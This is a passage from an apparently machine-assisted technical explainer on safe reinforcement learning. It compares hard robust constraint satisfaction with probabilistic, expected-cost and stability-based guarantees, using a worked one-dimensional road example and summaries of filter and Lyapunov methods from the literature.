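# Stability and bounded violation rates as substitutes for guaranteed constraint satisfaction in safe reinforcement learning

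## What a learning agent is asked to keep safe

In safe reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error but must also respect limits on what they do. For example, a drone must avoid obstacles while it learns to fly faster. In the strict form of this requirement, the agent never breaks a constraint, whatever disturbance occurs within a stated range. Engineers can seldom prove this when they don't know exactly how the system behaves, so much of the field proves something else. Some methods guarantee that the system is stable, which means roughly that it stays near a target state or settles towards it. Others guarantee that violations stay below a set cost, frequency or probability.

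### The agent, the system and the constraints

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a robot. At each time step the agent reads the state and chooses an *action*, which control engineers call an input or a control. The system then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions.

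The *dynamics* are the law by which one state leads to the next. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that puts control theory and reinforcement learning into one notation, write them as

x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),

where x_k is the state at step k, u_k the action and w_k the *disturbance*, an influence on the next state that the agent does not control. A gust of wind is the obvious case. Ignorance is another: a robot may carry a load of unknown mass, or share its space with people whose plans it cannot know. Robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for the worst case, puts unknown dynamics and noise together into one bounded set and asks the controller to cope with everything in it. In this sense an error in the agent's model counts as a disturbance too.

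The *constraint set* contains the states the system may occupy and the actions it may take. For a self-driving car, the permitted states might be those inside the lane, and the permitted actions might be those the steering and brakes can deliver.

A system with a single number x as its state makes all of this concrete:

next state = 1.2x + u + w

The control u must lie between −1 and 1, the disturbance w lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the constraint is that x stays between −5 and 5. For example, x could be a vehicle's distance from the middle of a road whose edges are at −5 and 5.

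Without control the system diverges, because each step multiplies the state by 1.2. Starting from x = 1 with no disturbance, the state passes 5 at the ninth step. Control can counteract this growth, but not from every state. At x = 5 the constraint still holds, but under the worst disturbance even the strongest push towards the middle leaves the next state at 5.2. The constraint can therefore hold now even though no policy can guarantee that it will keep holding. The *robustly safe set* is the set of states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever, against every allowed disturbance.

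In the same example, model error uses up part of the allowance for disturbances. Suppose the true factor is 1.22 but the agent's model uses 1.2. The prediction is then off by 0.02x, which is at most 0.1 inside the constraint set. This error can take up half of the 0.2 allowance, leaving 0.1 for the wind.

### Why learning by trial conflicts with safety

The example has no reward. A designer could reward the vehicle for speed, comfort or closeness to some target without changing which states are allowed. Ordinary reinforcement learning defines the agent's goal only through the reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over a run (an *episode*), usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

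The algorithm searches for a better policy in a loop. It runs its current policy, often with some randomness added, and records the states, actions and rewards. It then estimates which actions led to better returns than the alternatives, shifts the policy towards them, and runs the new policy. Model-based algorithms also fit a model of the dynamics to the data and plan with it, while model-free algorithms use only the recorded experience.

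To learn, the agent has to try actions whose results it does not know. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of random exploration can lead the agent into states where it damages itself or things around it. It may also repeat its mistakes. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a standard agent typically carries out undesired actions several times before it learns which actions earn reward.

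Suppose the vehicle in the example is at x = 3.5 and the agent does not yet know which way the control pushes. Without a model, it can find out only by trying a control. If it tries u = −1, the next state is 3.2 plus the disturbance. If it tries u = +1, the next state is 5.2 even with no disturbance, so a single trial violates the constraint.

Turning off random actions does not remove the problem. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that as long as the dynamics are uncertain, the consequences of any action are uncertain too, so every interaction with the environment is in that sense exploratory.

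An obvious remedy is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a constraint. This often helps, but an agent that learns only from experience has to incur the penalty before it can learn to avoid it. If the designer leaves something out of the penalty, the agent can also earn a high reward by unsafe means. Expected return is also an average, so it can hide rare disasters. García and Fernández illustrate this with a small decision problem that Heger published in 1994. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the other 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses the first. In the worst case, the first policy earns only 44 + 2γ, while the second still earns 310 + 2γ. The agent gains one point on average but risks earning 266 fewer in the worst case. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats safety as more than another reward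 term because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and may be unacceptable even during training.

### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" covers two different guarantees, one that the agent breaks no constraint while it learns and another about the final policy.

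Safety during training matters more on a real machine, where crashes are physical, than in a simulator, where a crash only wastes some computing time and only the finished policy needs to be safe. García and Fernández discuss the helicopter control task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which ranked entries only by their performance after learning. The winning team included neural networks that imitated error-free teacher policies in the initial population of an evolutionary search. This helped the search find good policies quickly and indirectly reduced crashes. García and Fernández argue that avoiding catastrophes during learning becomes valuable when a real robot has to learn while it works.

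An experiment by Brunke and colleagues shows the difference between the two promises. They trained agents to stabilise a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it, with limits on the cart's position, and any violation ended the attempt. One agent used standard PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular model-free algorithm. A second used PPO with a penalty for coming close to a violation. A third added a safety layer to PPO, which changes each proposed action to the nearest one that a learned approximation of the constraints classes as safe. Each approach gathered more than nine hours of simulated experience, and the researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds. After learning, the two constraint-aware versions performed as well as standard PPO, but they had committed substantially fewer violations during training, and the version with the safety layer had committed the fewest.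 The safety layer also needed careful tuning of the parameter that sets how early it reacts to a near violation, and on a real cart that tuning could itself cause some violations.

Krasowski and colleagues cite evidence that trained agents struggle in deployment with states unlike those they met in training, so a policy that commits no violations at the end of training may still violate constraints in use. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) deals only with the deployment stage. It assesses whether an operator should use a policy, already trained by some other method, under a specified range of operating stresses. Wrongly approving a policy is the more serious mistake because it can lead to violations, whereas wrongly withholding approval only means relying on the existing controller for longer.

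Researchers differ on what counts as safe reinforcement learning. Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it gives hard guarantees during both training and deployment, and their survey excludes work that only verifies a policy after training. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) also ask for constraint satisfaction in both phases. This requirement is sensible for a robot that learns among people, but it is demanding because the guarantee must hold from the start of training, when the agent knows least.

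### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues sort guarantees by strength. They describe each constraint by a function c of the state, action and disturbance, and the system meets the constraint when c is zero or less. In the road example, c = |x| − 5 is negative on the road, zero at the edge and positive beyond it.

**Level III, hard constraints.** The inequality c ≤ 0 holds for every constraint at every time step. The vehicle never leaves the road.

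**Level II, or probabilistic, constraints** require that c ≤ 0 with probability at least p at each time step, where the designer chooses p. With p = 0.99, the vehicle may have up to a 1 per cent chance of being off the road at any given step. The formula bounds the probability of a violation at each step, but does not directly bound it over a whole journey.

At **Level I**, constraint satisfaction is encouraged. One version replaces c ≤ 0 with c ≤ ε, where the optimiser may choose the amount of violation ε, and adds a penalty to the objective that grows with ε. The vehicle may leave the road if the benefit outweighs the penalty. Another version sums c over the episode and requires only that the expected total stay below a threshold d.

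The limit on expected total cost is in the lowest class because an expected total does not show which episodes or steps contain the violations. A policy can meet the limit exactly and still break the constraint at particular moments. The limit is a precise inequality, and it is the form of constraint used in the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a framework common in safe reinforcement learning. A researcher can prove that a policy satisfies this inequality, which makes the claim about the expected total more certain but does not guarantee that the policy respects the constraint at every step.

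The sum can also hide violations if c can be negative, because safe steps can then offset unsafe ones. In the example, nine steps in the middle of the road contribute −45, and a tenth step at x = 15, far off the road, contributes +10. The total is −35, well below the limit. For that reason, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use a cost between 0 and 1 in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Here, the cost could be 1 for each step off the road and 0 otherwise.

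The levels often occur together in one system. In the usual case, according to Brunke and colleagues, limits on the actions are hard because the motors cannot exceed them, while limits on the state are soft. The level a method can reach depends heavily on what its designers know beforehand. In Brunke and colleagues' review, methods that start from a model of the dynamics typically reach Level II or III, and reinforcement learning methods without such a model generally stay at Level I. Krasowski and colleagues similarly explain that a hard guarantee needs a model that covers every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including the disturbances. Where nobody can bound the errors and disturbances by a set, they consider probabilistic methods the suitable choice. Soft methods need no explicit model, which is a large part of their appeal, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend them where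 unsafe actions do no major damage.

The levels grade how firmly a guarantee holds but don't specify what it must cover. The review by Brunke and colleagues lists three kinds of safety constraint: limits on states, limits on actions, and stability guarantees, such as a robot's motion converging to a desired path. Kushwaha and Biron also include stability, after first defining safety as never entering an unsafe set. Control theorists usually prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls along every trajectory until the system reaches its target.

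As a result, two methods can have the same level but guarantee different things. Brunke and colleagues describe a group of controllers that learn the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. These controllers, which researchers have demonstrated on a quadrotor, guarantee stability at Level II, meaning that the aircraft very probably settles. The review adds that they do not account for state and action constraints, so the aircraft could still hit a wall before it settles.

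Even among researchers who mean constraints on states and costs, the word "safe" covers a range of claims. Wachi and colleagues set out seven common formulations. One bounds the expected total cost of an episode, another the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in it. A stricter one demands that the cost stay below a threshold at every step with probability one. An agent may satisfy one of these and fail another on the same system, so the bare statement that a method is safe conveys little until three questions have answers:

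- What event does the guarantee exclude? It may be a single step outside the constraint set, an expensive episode, a high average cost, or a failure to settle at the target.
- Over which disturbances does it hold? A guarantee may cover everything in a bounded set, only disturbances drawn from an assumed distribution, or no disturbance at all.
- With what probability does it hold? Chance can enter through the system's own randomness and also through the data, since an agent that learned its model from an unlucky sample may have a proof about the wrong system.

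## Constraint satisfaction against every allowed disturbance

*Robust constraint satisfaction* is the strict form of safety, in which the agent never breaks a constraint, whatever allowed disturbance occurs. Write X for the permitted states, U for the permitted actions and W for the allowed disturbances. A policy π satisfies the constraints robustly from a starting state x_0 if

x_k ∈ X and π(x_k) ∈ U, for every step k = 0, 1, 2, … and every sequence w_0, w_1, w_2, … of disturbances in W.

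A single policy has to work for all the sequences, including the one in which the wind always blows at full strength towards the nearer edge of the road. The definition does not use probabilities, so a sequence that would occur once in a million years counts as much as a typical one.

### The robustly safe set

Such a policy exists only for starting states in the robustly safe set S. This set is the largest subset of X in which every state x has an action u in U that keeps the next state in S for every disturbance w in W. The agent chooses u before it learns w, so the same action must work against all disturbances. Requiring the next state to lie in S, rather than only in X, ensures that a suitable action exists there and at every later step.

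In the road example, the next state is 1.2x + u + w and the road's edges are at −5 and 5. Take a vehicle to the right of the middle, so that x is positive. Its best action is u = −1 and the worst disturbance is w = 0.2. The vehicle can avoid drifting further out only if

1.2x − 1 + 0.2 ≤ x, which gives x ≤ 4.

The same calculation holds on the left, so S is the interval from −4 to 4. At x = 4, the strongest push towards the middle just holds the vehicle in place against the worst wind. Beyond 4, the worst wind multiplies the vehicle's distance from 4 by at least 1.2 at each step, whatever the agent does. Under the strongest push and the worst wind, a vehicle at x = 4.5, which is still on the road, moves to 4.6, 4.72, 4.864 and then 5.04, so it leaves the road at the fourth step.

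S also determines which actions are safe. An action is safe if the worst next state is still within 4 of the middle, which means that 1.2x + u must lie between −3.8 and 3.8. At x = 2, every available action is safe. At x = 3, the control may be at most 0.2, at x = 3.5 at most −0.4, and at x = 4 it must be −1. An agent restricted to safe actions can experiment freely near the middle of the road but has fewer choices as it approaches 4.

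Few real systems allow this calculation by hand, and engineers have developed several ways to enforce the same standard on larger ones.

### Tube-based model predictive control

In model predictive control, the controller computes the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, applies only the first action, and then plans again from the new state. The plan relies on a model, and the true system will deviate from it. Brunke and colleagues describe a common robust version, which keeps the deviation inside a bounded *tube* around the plan. It works as follows:

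1. The controller plans with a *nominal* model that leaves out the disturbances.
2. A simple feedback rule pushes the true state back towards the planned state.
3. The designer calculates how far the disturbances can drive the true state from the plan despite this correction. That distance is the width of the tube.
4. The controller tightens the constraints on the plan by the width of the tube, and also sets aside enough control for the correction.

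In the road example, let e be the difference between the true and the planned state. If the feedback rule adds −1.2e to the planned control, the next difference is 1.2e − 1.2e + w = w, so the true state stays within 0.2 of the plan. The correction uses at most 0.24 of the control, which leaves controls between −0.76 and 0.76 for the plan. With these controls, the plan can hold any position up to 3.8. Adding the tube's 0.2 gives 4, the edge of the robustly safe set, so the method covers the whole set in this example. On larger systems, a fixed correction can produce a tube wider than necessary, and the controller then rejects some safe states.

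A finite plan must also end in a safe state. Otherwise the vehicle could follow a ten-step plan that stays on the road but finishes at 4.9, with no guaranteed way back. The controller therefore requires the last planned state to lie in a *terminal set*, within which a known backup controller can keep the system forever.

The designer must know the nominal model, the feedback rule, the terminal set and a bound on everything the model leaves out. The controller must also solve an optimisation problem at every step. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this often limits robust predictive control of fast systems to linear models. Moving obstacles can make the terminal set change with time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee when it does.

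### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the robustly safe set directly, by treating control as a game against the disturbance. It starts from a margin g(x) that is non-negative inside the constraint set and negative outside. On the road, g(x) = 5 − |x|. Let V_k(x) be the smallest margin that occurs over the next k steps if the controller tries to keep the margin large and the disturbance acts to make it small. Then V_0(x) = g(x), and each further step follows from the one before:

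V_{k+1}(x) = the smaller of g(x) and max over u of min over w of V_k(next state).

If V_k(x) is negative, the disturbance can force a violation within k steps. On the road, V_0 is non-negative up to 5. V_1 is non-negative up to 4.83, because the worst next state from there is 5. The limits for V_2, V_3 and V_4 are 4.69, 4.58 and 4.48. At 4.5, V_3 is still non-negative but V_4 is negative, which matches the four steps found above. The limits converge to 4 as k increases.

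In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Its solution also gives a controller, which takes the action that achieves the maximum. Krasowski and colleagues describe learning systems that let the agent act freely inside the safe set and switch to this controller at its boundary.

The method handles nonlinear dynamics and constraint sets of any shape, provided the designer has a model and a bounded disturbance set. Its weakness is computation, because the standard algorithms store a value for every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points for each state variable, four variables need 100 million values and six need a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four state variables. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues put it at six, which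 is how many a quadrotor has even when it can move only in a vertical plane.

Two alternatives can handle more state variables. *Set-based reachability* propagates a single set with a simple shape through the dynamics and checks whether it stays inside the safe states. For most shapes, the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but the method cannot represent arbitrary non-convex sets. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate the value function, which works for dozens of variables but doesn't prove that the constraints hold without a further check.

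### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter sits between the agent and the system. It executes the agent's proposed action if it can certify that action as safe, and otherwise executes a different one. The agent can use any learning algorithm. A sound filter may reject some safe actions, but it never lets an unsafe one through.

Krasowski and colleagues sort the designs by what happens to a rejected action. In *action replacement*, the filter substitutes another certified action, such as a random safe one or the output of a fail-safe controller. In *action projection*, it executes the certified action closest to the proposal. *Action masking* limits the agent's choices to certified actions before it selects one.

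A *control barrier function* gives the filter a quick test. It is a function h that is zero or more on a safe set and negative outside. In discrete time the filter accepts an action only if, for every allowed disturbance,

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state), with η greater than 0 and at most 1.

If h is non-negative now, the right-hand side is non-negative, so h is non-negative at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. The number η sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. For the right side of the road, h = 4 − x, so at x = 3 the remaining distance is 1. With η = 1 the vehicle may cover all of that distance in one step, which permits controls up to 0.2, while with η = 0.5 it may cover only half, which lowers the limit to −0.3. The continuous-time version requires the rate of change of h to be at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with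 α(0) = 0. The state can then move quickly towards the boundary from far away but cannot cross it.

When the action enters the dynamics linearly, finding the closest acceptable action is usually a quadratic program, which computers solve fast. Finding h is harder. The constraint itself, h = 5 − x, doesn't work, because at x = 5 the condition requires a control of −1.2 or less and the vehicle can provide only −1. A valid barrier function therefore has to describe the robustly safe set or a smaller set with the same property. Krasowski and colleagues note that the work of constructing one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

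*Predictive safety filters* avoid describing the safe set in advance. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) motivates them with the example of a car. Driving comfortably requires planning far ahead, but checking whether the car could still brake to a safe speed requires only a short plan. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposed action, respects the constraints throughout and ends in a terminal set. If such a plan can start with the proposed action itself, the filter allows that action.

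Once one such plan exists, another exists at every later step, because the filter can drop the action it has just executed from the previous plan and append one from the terminal set's backup controller. This argument assumes that the system moves exactly as predicted. Disturbances make it deviate, so the filter needs a tube or a similar device to restore the guarantee.

Solving these problems on the machine takes time that is hard to predict. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the solver with a neural network that imitates about ten solver iterations, and learned the coefficients of the quadratic program by trial and error. In their simulations, it intervened less and computed faster than a conventional predictive filter. They also offer a certification method that searches all states in a safe polytope and all proposed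 actions for a case where the filter would let the next state leave the polytope. The search needs the matrices of a linear model, so only the training is model-free. It also predicts the next state without a disturbance term, so passing the search proves safety only for undisturbed operation, which does not meet the robust standard.

### Filtered learning in experiments

Hard guarantees are rare in the literature. Krasowski and colleagues found 620 papers on safe or verified learning, of which 47 met their definition of provable safety. They compared replacement, projection and masking filters on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane. They used five learning configurations with ten random seeds each, and all the filters for a task used the same robustly safe states.

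The filtered agents never violated the constraints, while the unfiltered agents violated them both during training and after converging. The filtered agents also converged about as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster, and earned more reward at the start. On the quadrotor, action replacement earned the highest average reward of the three designs and intervened least. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened raised performance further, to above the average of the unfiltered agents.

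Projection did worse partly because it moves a rejected action only as far as the edge of the safe range. The next state then tends to lie near the boundary, where few safe actions remain. Small numerical errors could also leave the optimisation problem without a solution, so the implementation needed a fallback.

These results show that filtering can sacrifice little when the designer already has a good safe set. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because the experimenters drew the quadrotor's disturbances at random from the allowed set, and random disturbances seldom push in the worst direction for long. Protection against sustained worst-case disturbances comes from the calculation of the safe set, which used dynamics linearised around hovering. Converting the set into the form that the filters needed required too much computation for systems with many more variables.

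Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build a filter without such a model. Their method adds nonlinear functions of the state as extra coordinates, chosen so that the enlarged state evolves almost linearly. (This is the idea behind *Koopman* methods.) They fitted the linear model to 10,000 random transitions and then measured on held-out data how far its predictions of the barrier value were off. The 95th percentile of that error became a safety margin ρ, and the filter required

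h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state) + ρ.

If the true error never exceeds ρ, the extra margin covers it and the earlier proof still holds. The proof also assumes that an action satisfying the inequality always exists. When none did, the program added *slack*, which relaxed the inequality with a large penalty, and executed an action without a certificate. The researchers combined the filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm. The table shows the final evaluation results averaged over three seeds. The violation rate is the share of time steps on which the barrier value was negative.

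| Task | Margin ρ | Violation rate, SAC | Violation rate, filtered | Return, SAC | Return, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, stabilise | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Cart-pole, track | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0% | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| Quadrotor, stabilise | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 196.0 | 195.5 |
| Quadrotor, track | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 195.8 | 170.6 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% | 3,803 | 2,607 |
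| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% | 7,741 | 2,290 |

There are reasons to be cautious about the cart-pole results, which appear to show safety with no loss of performance. The filtered agent's violation rate of zero comes from the final evaluation. During training, the barrier value became positive only at some point in the first 20,000 of 150,000 steps, which implies earlier violations. The filtered and unfiltered agents also had the same average cost on the stabilisation task, 9.6, although their violation rates were 0 and 23 per cent. The paper also reports a smallest barrier value of about 1.94, but the cart must stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, so its distance to the nearer limit can never exceed 0.2 metres. The barrier in the code may have used a different limit or scale from the stated constraint. Until that is clear, the zero violation rate shows only that the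 agent respected the barrier as implemented.

On the quadrotor, a barrier on altitude alone gave the filter almost no influence, because thrust changes the vehicle's vertical speed first and its altitude only afterwards. The researchers replaced it with a barrier on a weighted sum of altitude and vertical speed, which limits the speed of descent near the minimum altitude. Even so, simply penalising violations in the reward did about as well on the tracking task, with a violation rate of 0.7 per cent and a higher return of 192.7.

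The filter failed on the two walking robots. Their speed changes abruptly when their feet strike the ground, and the nearly linear model predicted this badly, so ρ became very large. In Kushwaha and Biron's inequality, a larger ρ requires a higher barrier value at the next step, which makes the constraint harder to satisfy, although they argue that the large margin made it trivially easy. The more plausible explanation is that often no action could satisfy the constraint and the slack let unsafe actions through, which fits the high slack rates they report. On Walker, a variant of SAC that limits expected total cost reached a violation rate of 3.3 per cent and a slightly higher return than the filter.

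Stricter settings did not make the method work. With η lowered from 0.9 to 0.7, the filter overrode the Walker agent on 85 per cent of steps and the return fell sharply to about 26. At η = 0.5, the condition was so often impossible to meet that the filter changed few actions, and violations rose to 84.5 per cent. Each setting had only one training run, but a margin too large for the robot's actuators would explain both outcomes.

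### When a filter costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a filter that restricts exploration does not limit what the agent can finally achieve, though researchers often assume it must. Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. The agent trains in an environment that includes the filter, and the operator deploys the policy with the same filter.

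The argument uses both properties. The filter turns whatever the agent proposes into safe behaviour, so a filtered agent can never do better than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so it earns the same return with the filter as without it. The highest return in the filtered environment therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy. If a learning algorithm comes within ε of the highest return in the filtered environment, its executed behaviour earns a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

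The theorem's assumptions are strong. Training must start inside the robustly safe set, the rewards must be bounded, and neither the dynamics nor the filter may change over time, so the theorem does not cover a filter that enlarges its safe set as the agent learns more about the system. The conclusion about learning also assumes an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind. Convergence proofs exist for simple table-based methods, but in general they do not carry over to deep neural networks.

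The most important premise is that the filter is least restrictive. Suppose a task on the example road rewards the vehicle for staying as close as possible to x = 4, and the designer uses a filter that keeps it within 3 of the middle. This filter is safe, since the worst next state from x = 3 is 2.8. But the agent can never reach the better positions between 3 and 4, however long it trains. Avoiding this loss requires the exact robustly safe set, which grid methods can compute only for systems with a few state variables.

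The theorem's comparison is also with the best *safe* policy, so a policy that accepts a rare violation may earn more. The theorem does not cover the speed of learning, so it is consistent with the finding by Krasowski and colleagues that penalizing interventions improved results within a limited training budget.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a common benchmark suite, using five seeds and learned approximations in place of a perfect filter. One filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits expected cost. The other filter simulated each proposed action followed by the learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car reached a known safe condition, such as standing still. Agents trained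 with this second filter committed no violations and matched or exceeded the returns of the other methods. On a task that rewards fast circling near a wall, they learned faster and ended with a clearly higher return, probably because the filter prevented many useless crashes.

The experiment supports the practice of training and deploying with the same permissive filter, but it cannot confirm the theorem because neither filter was perfect. The simulating filter's success also depends on an accurate simulator and on a stopped car being safe, a fallback that an aircraft in flight lacks.

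*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to two-player games, where the disturbance is an opponent. The robustly safe set then contains the states from which a player can remain safe whatever the opponent does. The paper proves that if both players use perfect filters and neither can gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, then neither could gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The proof does not cover an opponent who is willing to take unsafe actions to win. In simulated contests between four-legged robots that try to cross each other's line, agents trained with learned filters had higher win rates than agents trained with eight other safe learning methods.

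### Dependence on the disturbance bound

All these guarantees hold only if the real disturbances stay within the assumed set. Suppose the designer of the road vehicle allows for winds up to 0.2, but the real wind reaches 0.3. The calculation still gives x = 4 as a safe state. Under a steady wind of 0.3, however, even with the strongest push towards the middle, the vehicle moves from 4 to 4.1, then to 4.22, and leaves the road at the seventh step. The guarantees also depend on the sensors. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the agent must observe the state within known error bounds, so a provably safe vehicle also needs a verified perception system.

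Some disturbances have no correct bound. Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, under which a disturbance has a nonzero probability of exceeding any bound. Wabersich and colleagues note that the robust requirement can then be ill-posed, and their filter guarantees constraint satisfaction only with a chosen probability.

Estimating the bound from data has a similar effect. The margin in the Koopman filter was set so that about one held-out error in twenty would exceed it. Kushwaha and Biron calculate that to cover all errors of two barriers over 1,000 steps with 98 per cent probability, each check could fail at most once in 100,000 times. Their 2,000 calibration samples are too few to establish so low a rate, so the statistical procedure returns an infinite margin, which no action can satisfy. The samples also came from random behaviour, while the trained agent visits different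 states, where the model may be less accurate.

Assuming a larger bound on the disturbance is safer but leaves fewer positions that count as safe. If the wind on the example road can reach b, the robustly safe set extends to 5(1 − b) on each side. It covers the whole road when there is no wind, reaches 4 when b = 0.2, and reaches 3 when b = 0.4. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.4 as a precaution therefore removes a quarter of the safe positions, even if the stronger wind never comes. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious safety check can leave an automated car standing at the roadside forever. They add that, in practice, designers often weaken the specification and do not count violations that other road users make unavoidable.

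If the disturbance bound is too large, no action is safe against every allowed disturbance. In the road example, the robustly safe set is empty when b exceeds 5/6. Whatever the agent does, the wind can then leave the vehicle at least b from the middle, where even the strongest push can't hold it. A controller that must also satisfy a Lyapunov condition can be left with no valid action at a smaller bound, because every safe action may violate that condition. The filter can fall back on an emergency controller or relax the constraint, but neither restores the guarantee. For that, the designer needs stronger actuators, a wider road or evidence for a smaller bound.

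## Stability as a definition of safety

Some methods in safe reinforcement learning define safety as stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state. A designer may still be able to prove this without being able to bound the disturbances or compute the robustly safe set. For a self-driving car, the target might be a moderate speed in the middle of the lane. The rationale is that the agent may experiment if the car can recover from anything the agent tries. Control theorists have studied this kind of recovery since the 1890s, when the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov founded the theory of stability.

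### Stability, attraction and ultimate boundedness

Suppose there is no wind and the vehicle in the road example steers by u = −0.7x, capped at the control limits of −1 and 1. Within about 1.43 of the middle, the next state is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so each step halves the distance to the middle. Farther out, the control is at its limit, so on the right-hand side the next state is 1.2x − 1.

A vehicle at x = 0 stays there, which makes the middle of the road an *equilibrium*. Control theorists describe the behaviour around it with these terms:

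- An equilibrium is *stable* if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever.
- It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, the system converges to it from every state that is close enough.
- A *region of attraction* is a set of states from which the system stays in the set and converges to the equilibrium.

Under this steering rule, the vehicle returns to the middle from every position less than 5 away from it. At x = 5 the vehicle stays still, because 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, and beyond 5 it drifts away. Every interval from −r to r with r below 5 is therefore a region of attraction. A different rule would have different regions, so changing the agent's policy also changes which states count as safe.

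A steady wind of 0.2 can prevent convergence by holding the vehicle 0.4 from the middle. From there, a step without wind would halve the distance to 0.2, but the wind adds 0.2 back. For such systems, engineers prove *uniform ultimate boundedness*. A system has this property with ultimate bound η if, from every start within some distance b of the target, it comes within η of the target after a finite number of steps T and stays there. T may depend on the starting distance. In the example, b can be any distance below 4 and η any distance above 0.4. In the worst wind, a vehicle that starts at x = 3 passes through 2.8, 2.56 and 2.27 and is within 0.5 of the middle at the ninth step. It then stays within 0.5, since each later distance is at most 0.45. The definition does not limit the state during the first T steps.

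### Why a falling Lyapunov function is enough

Checking convergence directly would mean following every trajectory forever. A Lyapunov function replaces this with a check of single steps. It is a continuous function v that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after each step:

v(next state) < v(current state), for every state other than the target.

The usual intuition comes from energy. Friction drains the energy of a rolling ball, so the ball must come to rest, even if nobody can calculate where. In the road example without wind, v(x) = x² plays the role of energy for all distances below 5.

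Let the *level set* V(c) be the set of all states with v(x) ≤ c. Suppose that V(c) is bounded and that v decreases with every step the system takes from a state in V(c). If the system is at a state x in V(c), then v(next state) < v(x) ≤ c, so the next state is also in V(c). The same holds at every later step, so the system never leaves V(c).

If the dynamics and the policy are continuous, the trajectory also converges to the target. Along the trajectory, v keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. Suppose the limit were a positive number m. The trajectory would then stay forever among the states with v between m and c. By continuity, the decrease in v per step has a minimum Δ on this closed, bounded set, and Δ is positive. After more than (c − m)/Δ steps, v would be below m, a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and v is zero only at the target.

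The level set V(c) is therefore a region of attraction. With wind, x² is guaranteed to fall only at distances between 0.4 and 4, so the same reasoning gives ultimate boundedness instead of convergence. Neither result involves the constraint set, so a level set may contain forbidden states.

### Learning among Lyapunov-based controllers

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) is the earliest work in Kushwaha and Biron's review to bring Lyapunov functions into reinforcement learning. It built on a proposal in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000). The designer gives the agent a small set of ready-made controllers that each lower the same Lyapunov function L, and the agent learns when to switch between them. Because every choice lowers L, the guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, and even for an agent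 that acts at random.

Their main theorem is that if every available action either brings the system into a goal set or lowers L by at least Δ, the system reaches that set within L/Δ steps, rounded up. A second theorem covers randomness. If L is bounded and each step has at least some fixed chance of lowering it by Δ, the system reaches the goal set with probability one, and the probability that it has not yet arrived shrinks exponentially with time.

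Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. In their units, the hanging pendulum has energy 0, and a pendulum with energy 2 and no torque swings up and approaches the upright position. The Lyapunov function was 2 minus the current energy. Two controllers always raised the energy, one of them at half strength, and the torque switched off when the energy reached 2.

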